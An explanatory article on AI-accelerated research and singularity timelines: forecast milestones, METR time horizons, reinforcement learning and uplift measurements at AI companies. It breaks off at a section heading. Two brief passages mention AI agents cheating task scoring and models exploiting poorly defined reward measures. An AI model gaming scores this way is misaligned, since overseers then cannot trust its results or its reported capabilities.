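# AI-accelerated research and the timeline to a technological singularity

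## What a singularity is and what timeline forecasts measure

A technological singularity is a hypothesized period when machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer predict or keep up with the change. Most versions of the idea depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, the process is called an intelligence explosion. But a company could hand most of its research to AI and still see progress at a steady rate, because the remaining problems get harder or because it runs short of chips.

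For decades, mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists discussed the technological singularity. It is now a practical question because AI systems do part of the work at the companies that build them, and forecasters publish dates for when those systems might do all of it.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected people to reach such a machine through a theory of how the human brain stores meaning and memory, and he spent much of the paper on that theory. He also thought it more probable than not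 that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Vinge later quoted that passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. He first used it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technical progress approaching some "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he had meant ordinary progress and not the superhuman intellect that was central to Vinge's own idea. Vinge listed several ways such an intellect might arrive, including AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would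 be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely.

Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving engineers with very powerful machines that they could not improve further, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge.

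Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity more broadly in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines. He attributes the change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He calculates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expects AI to match human abilities by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts reconstructs the 2045 date, which appears to rest largely on a hardware trend and a guess at the amount of machine computation that would upend society.

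In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the function in Kurzweil's singularity as the rate of progress. Kurzweil, however, says growth would stay finite and would only look vertical to people who had not enhanced themselves.

### Three things people mean by the word

These writers described different events. Good described a process, runaway self-improvement. Vinge described a level of ability, now usually called superintelligence, at which AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kurzweil's singularity includes changes in the world outside the laboratory. Economists and forecasters use a similar concept, "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

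Runaway self-improvement, superintelligence and economic transformation could each happen without the others. Self-improvement could run away for a year and then stall short of superintelligence, or superintelligence could arrive after decades of steady work with no runaway. The economy might look much the same for some time after superintelligence arrives, because a system in a data center does not by itself build power stations or finish clinical trials. AI well short of superintelligence could also transform the economy if enough businesses used it.

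Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that they used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in roughly the same way. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Their near-unanimity deserves somewhat less weight because the interviewers had invited 182 people and had found seven of the participants by searching for papers on these topics.

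### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers set those numbers in two broad phases. In pre-training, the network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next, with each wrong guess changing the numbers slightly. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but only continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers train it to carry out work. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results can be scored, such as writing a program that must pass tests or calculating a sum, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts.

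A training run is the long computation that trains an AI model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, puts the training of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. Nobody wants to use that much computation on an untested idea, so researchers do most of the research beforehand, in experiments on smaller models or on short stretches of training. The computing power used for these experiments is called experiment compute.

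AI researchers spend most of their day on those experiments. They might suspect that a different mixture of data, or a different way of scoring attempts, would give a better model. They write the code, start the run, find out why it crashed, and start it again. Then they try to work out whether a small improvement is real and would hold at a hundred times the scale, a test that many ideas fail.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, divides AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Coding gets experiments built and running, while research taste covers choosing a direction, picking the experiments worth doing and learning the right thing from them. Faster coding is of limited use once every chip is in use, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. The group estimates that a top researcher gets about four times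 as much from an experiment as a median researcher does. Since August 2026, its forecasting model has also accounted for the delay between finding a better algorithm and training an AI model with it, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff.

### The milestones, in order

Forecasters used to ask when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would arrive, but the term has become less useful. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5, a model already on sale, was AGI. Cotra thought it was not, because it could not do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with narrower milestones.

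The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), which the AI Futures Project places at the point where the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this point and still want its engineers, because some of them catch mistakes that the AI misses. Older forecasts often refer to a much harder milestone, the superhuman coder. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a superhuman coder had to work at thirty times the speed of the company's best engineer.

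A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has the good judgment about what to build that an AC may still lack. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Many people expect the coder to come before the researcher. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 described a similar path, from help with programming to more autonomous work and eventually scientific discovery.

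Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including law and medicine as well as machine learning. To make this definition testable, the AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It should then be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

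Superintelligence comes last. In the same model, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Nobody has a way to measure such distances across all cognitive work, and the group says that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when a defined milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the interval between an early milestone, such as automated AI research, and a later one, such as superintelligence. Faster research can change either.

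At its ordinary pace, a hypothetical company at the start of 2027 needs four more years of work to automate AI research fully and another six to reach superintelligence. AI assistance might double that pace before full automation, and automated researchers might multiply it by six afterwards.

| What AI does to the pace | Research automated | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2031 | 2037 | 6 years |
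| Doubles it before automation only | 2029 | 2035 | 6 years |
| Multiplies it by six after automation only | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |
| Both | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |

In the third row, the date for automated research stays the same, but superintelligence comes five years sooner. Anyone following only the first date would have missed this change. Real acceleration would be more gradual than this, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that recursive self-improvement has no single starting point.

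People who use the same model can still forecast different takeoff speeds. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once disagreed about how quickly AI systems improve at research taste. Lifland set the parameter for this at 2.1, and Kokotajlo set it at 3.0. Lifland reported in a comment for the AI Futures Project that replacing only this value in Kokotajlo's settings with his own lengthened the time between AC and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

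### Reading a forecast

Two forecasters who both say "2028" may therefore be predicting different events, such as the AC and superintelligence. Mowshowitz lists other end points that people use, including the first effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Small differences in wording also matter. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound nearly the same. The results also depended heavily on whether the question asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given chance. Most of the respondents had probably not thought hard about these questions.

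Even with the milestone fixed, "2028" might be a median or a mode. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, so a forecaster with a 2028 median should not be surprised if it arrives in 2031. The mode is the single most likely year. It usually falls before the median, because the probability is concentrated in the near future and the rest is spread over many decades. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the AC, since replaced, has this typical shape. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

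The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the single year its authors thought most likely (the mode), and their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025. According to its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers compared the old mode with an output of the new model and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become.

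The AI Futures Project gets its percentages by running its model many times with different plausible values for the quantities it is unsure of. The spread of arrival dates gives the distribution, which its forecasters then adjust by judgment. The model gave Lifland a median of late 2030, for example, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he did not know about and for possible shortages of training data.

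Many recent forecasts also assume "no deliberate slowdown". Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Before that, its forecasters had not settled whether to make this assumption, and some were assuming the opposite of what their own documentation implied. Lifland and colleagues stated this assumption when they wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027.

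To turn such a number into an unconditional prediction, the reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% for a milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a pause long enough to rule that date out. The unconditional figure is three quarters of 60%, or 45%. Two people could agree on the conditional figure and still disagree widely on the unconditional one, because only one of them expects governments to act. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the same post. If they get one before the end of 2027, nobody will be able to score their forecast, because it assumes no slowdown.

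## Why gains from post-training shortened forecasts

Many forecasters brought their dates forward in 2025 and 2026, partly because companies had changed how they train AI models. For years, most improvement had come from pre-training larger networks on more text. Companies then put much more effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score. Models began to improve faster at coding, mathematics and agent work, meaning long tasks in which a model uses tools such as a command line. Much of AI research consists of such work, so automated research seemed closer.

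### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, a task might be a faulty program together with tests that the repaired program must pass. The model attempts the repair many times, say sixteen, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. If two pass, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other fourteen less likely. The tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, because if it always succeeds or always fails, the algorithm has no mix of successes and failures to compare.

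Pre-training relies on published text, which contains many finished programs and proofs but few records of the failed attempts behind them. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own attempts, so it can pick up habits such as testing a result or abandoning a bad approach if those habits raise its score.

Small gains in reliability make a large difference to long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to repair a mistake, it will finish the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time.

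This kind of training could shorten timelines for several reasons. It reuses an existing model, so a company can try new tasks and scoring methods without repeating all of pre-training. It also improves the model's coding skills, which the company needs to build its next model. And it began as a small part of the training budget, so companies could expand it many times over without buying many more chips.

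### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for forecasting over many years because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge the AI systems of 2035. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addressed this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

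METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives two hours if one person took one hour and another took four. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

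p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, so the same scale covers both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and models that write complex programs.

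On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task.

### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170, with about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. The doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but for models released since 2023 it fell to a little over four months.

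| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (interval 129–211) | 131 days (interval 107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of this change came from the choice of tasks. Revising the set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. But growth was also faster among recent models on the original tasks.

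On the revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes in 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours and twenty minutes late that year. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. METR could not give a more exact figure because its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

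METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

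Progress fell short of some expectations. In August 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by then. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

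Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that uncertainty, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November, the best models were close to the top of Cotra's original range.

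### Where the two trends lead

The choice of doubling time can move a forecast date by more than a year. The table below starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and extends it at the two rates.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |

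Each further doubling widens the gap between the two columns by three months. METR's original seven-month trend, starting from the models of early 2025, reached tasks of one working month in 2030, so even the slower column now gives an earlier date.

The past year offers a rough test of the two rates. From Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, doubling every 196 days would have given a horizon of about 19 hours a year later, and doubling every 131 days about 37 hours. The actual horizon of about a work week is much closer to the second figure, although METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

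Forecasters have relied heavily on this measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group's model also includes a parameter that allows doublings to get easier over time. There is little data for setting this parameter, and one of the original paper's main authors noted in a list of the measure's limits, written for METR in January 2026, that the value chosen can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

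### When reinforcement learning runs out of room

Reinforcement learning can grow faster than a company's total training compute only while it uses a small share of that compute. Suppose that share is 10%, and the company increases its reinforcement learning tenfold each year while its total compute grows 3.5-fold. The share rises to 29% after one year and 82% after two. In the third year, reinforcement learning can grow only about fourfold, even if it uses all the compute, and after that it can grow no faster than compute does. If the share had started at 1%, reinforcement learning would have taken more than four years to reach this limit. The timing of a slowdown therefore depends on the starting share, which companies rarely publish.

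*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. Training compute and time horizons had both historically grown three- to fourfold a year. In 2024 and 2025, horizons grew about tenfold a year, but compute growth did not accelerate to match. If reinforcement learning was responsible, the extra growth should fade as its share of compute rises.

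The 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026 shows no such slowdown. The 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, may have shown an earlier sign of one. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw it grow faster up to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and then return to its older rate. This is weak evidence, because METR derives the 80% and 50% horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Getting better at very hard tasks can flatten a model's curve and so lower its 80% horizon.

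Help from AI in research could also hide a slowdown by speeding up other improvements just as the gains from reinforcement learning fade. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent acceleration to AI adding research labor and some to reinforcement learning having made progress easier. Only the acceleration from added AI labor is direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

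Even if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the gains already made would remain. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every three and a half months leaves horizons about ten times longer than the old rate would have. That is about two years of progress at the old rate, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown still has reason to give an earlier date than they would have given before 2024.

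### What a time horizon leaves out

A 40-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people would. A company can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than 40 hours, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The METR author also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. A model with a longer horizon may need help less often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out.

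Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In METR's follow-up research, they were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and require no knowledge of a company's history or code. The human times METR uses are for someone like a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than an employee already familiar with the project. Most months-long projects also involve working with other people, which none of the tasks behind the January estimates did.

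Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Mistakes in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration since 2025. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

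A tenfold increase in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their growth in those years but cannot explain their rapid growth since.

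A computer can score the answers to all of these tasks, and companies use tasks of this kind for reinforcement learning. Models may therefore improve faster on METR's tasks than on the rest of a researcher's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

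### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Mathematics shows how far AI can go in a field where a computer can check the results. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier. In 2025, they performed at gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own. An AI system then took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award. By early December, AI had also produced proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

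In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI research to go the same way as mathematics, where he argues AI succeeded through great persistence and an unusual ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. He thinks AI research rewards the same strengths, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new training method gives a better model and does not need a theory of why. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers had found its central mechanism useful before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher whom Patel cites, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

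The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and he sees "very little evidence that" AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the theorist Mark Braverman also leaves those tasks to people, and he wants mathematicians to decide for themselves what the subject should become.

Patel accepts that progress has favored well-defined problems, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability Ord describes. He also thinks this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company would gain a great deal from a long list of small improvements in training, while a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to mathematicians, who want to understand their subject.

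This reply is convincing for improvements that a company can test with little compute. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and a proof that passes remains valid. Testing an idea for training a model requires experiments that use more compute, and a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. Persistence therefore takes more compute in AI research, and choosing which ideas to test matters more. That choice is part of what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, and it has much in common with asking a good question.

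Cindy Wu raised a different problem on the social network X. Somebody has to define a score worth improving before an AI system can improve it. A poor definition rewards models for exploiting it, and Wu argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that resist exploitation. In Wu's view, Patel skips the hard part by assuming that AI will automate the data as well.

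Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. Pre-training has a built-in measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked for text and images in general. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these later proved useful in many other fields.

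Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. Patel concludes that an AI good at machine-learning research could do this work too.

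His examples answer Wu best for pre-training, which already has a measure of progress. Post-training needs new tasks and new ways of scoring them, and someone has to judge whether a higher score reflects the ability the company wanted. METR tested something close to this in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. The same summary says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", which is hard to reconcile with that verdict.

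On either account, models are much weaker at designing evaluations than at coding, which supports Wu. But METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", so models are improving at designing evaluations too. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

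## How much AI helps the people who build AI

AI may speed up research long before it can do research alone, because a model that cannot design a useful evaluation can still write and debug the code for one. Forecasters use the term "labor uplift" for the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work. With an uplift of 2, a hundred researchers get as much done as two hundred would without AI. Controlled trials give the best evidence of how large the uplift is, but METR's trials only cover tools up to early 2026. For newer models, the evidence is mostly companies' own counts of code, spending and tasks, and what their staff believe.

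### The 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects for $150 an hour. Each developer listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the average times should reflect the effect of AI rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

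In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) recounts that they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date, because those developers used the models of early 2025, before coding agents that could work unattended for long stretches were in wide use. Their misjudgment is still relevant because many later uplift figures come from asking people how much AI helps them.

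### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
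| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new results are consistent with AI having no effect on developers' speed. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

The trouble was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

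The measured saving from AI can be much too low if developers keep the tasks where it helps most out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

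Agents also made it hard to measure how long tasks took. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some could not say how much time they had spent on a task. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Work done with AI also sometimes differed from work done without it, for instance in how many tests a developer wrote.

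METR therefore treats its estimate as a probable lower bound, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as unreliable. METR could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of the keenest AI users would refuse to take part. It could also set the tasks itself, but the results would be less representative of people's real work. Amy Deng tried a third approach, described in METR's *Notes*. She examined 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using the coding agent Claude Code to see whether they could provide an upper bound on the time saved.

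None of these trials included staff at a frontier AI company. Those staff get new models before the public does and can run many agents at once, so AI may well speed up their work more. But they also spend time waiting for experiments to finish, and writing code faster does little to shorten that wait.

### More code than before

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of any company. According to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb once Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in.

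By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic says in a footnote that the 80% figure may be too low, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the code not credited to Claude includes some that other programs generated automatically. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share had been 50% the previous fall.

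If AI writes 90% of the code, the total is ten times what it was only if engineers still type as much as before. They type less, and much of the added code is code that nobody would have paid a person to write. One guess, made for these reasons in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is that a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity.

One of Anthropic's own examples fits this explanation. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so although they were useful, they did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

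Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. People disagree about how far to discount it. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

A simple formula shows what such an estimate depends on. Suppose a researcher's output equals C^a × H^(1−a), where C is the amount of useful code, H is everything else the researcher contributes, and a is the weight of code in the result. If C rises eightfold and H stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 1.7 if a is a quarter, 2 if it is a third and 2.8 if it is a half. If each line of code is worth only half as much as before, C rises fourfold instead, and a weight of one third gives 1.6. Modest disagreements about the value of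 the code can therefore move the estimate above or below 2.

Evidence from outside AI companies suggests that AI increases useful output much less than it increases the amount of code. A study of more than 700 software firms, summarized in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), found that coding agents greatly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software their firms shipped. METR found that open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes by recent agents that had passed a benchmark's automated tests.

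The second finding applies less to Anthropic, whose figures count only code that it accepted. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as at other firms, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now checks every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

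### Agents at OpenAI, and how often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how heavily the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median member of the research organization was using more than $600 of computation a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The user at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, which would come to more than $1.75 million over 250 working days. The 90th-percentile figure had been around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer, according to Patel.

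Those sums show that OpenAI considers the agents worth a great deal, because it could have used many of the same chips for experiments. But the amount spent does not measure what OpenAI got in return. Spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model or have several agents try the same task, and OpenAI does not pay its own retail prices.

OpenAI also adds up the hours that agents run. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in June, those at the 99th percentile of all OpenAI's daily users regularly had agents do more than 60 hours of work in a day by running many of them side by side.

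If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI's research staff would in effect have quadrupled. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that it can be worth much less. In April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, but they took a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people had. The compute cost $18,000, which was still a bargain. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

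OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

The longer these interventions take, the more they limit uplift. If a researcher spends half an hour explaining, correcting and checking a task that would otherwise take six hours, AI has made them twelve times faster at it, but only twice as fast if they spend three hours. OpenAI's figure does not distinguish between these cases, because it counts each as one task with human intervention.

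OpenAI offers some less direct signs that agents save its researchers time. During 2026, fewer people attended the office hours that teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without help from AI. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures do.

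### Work that Claude leads

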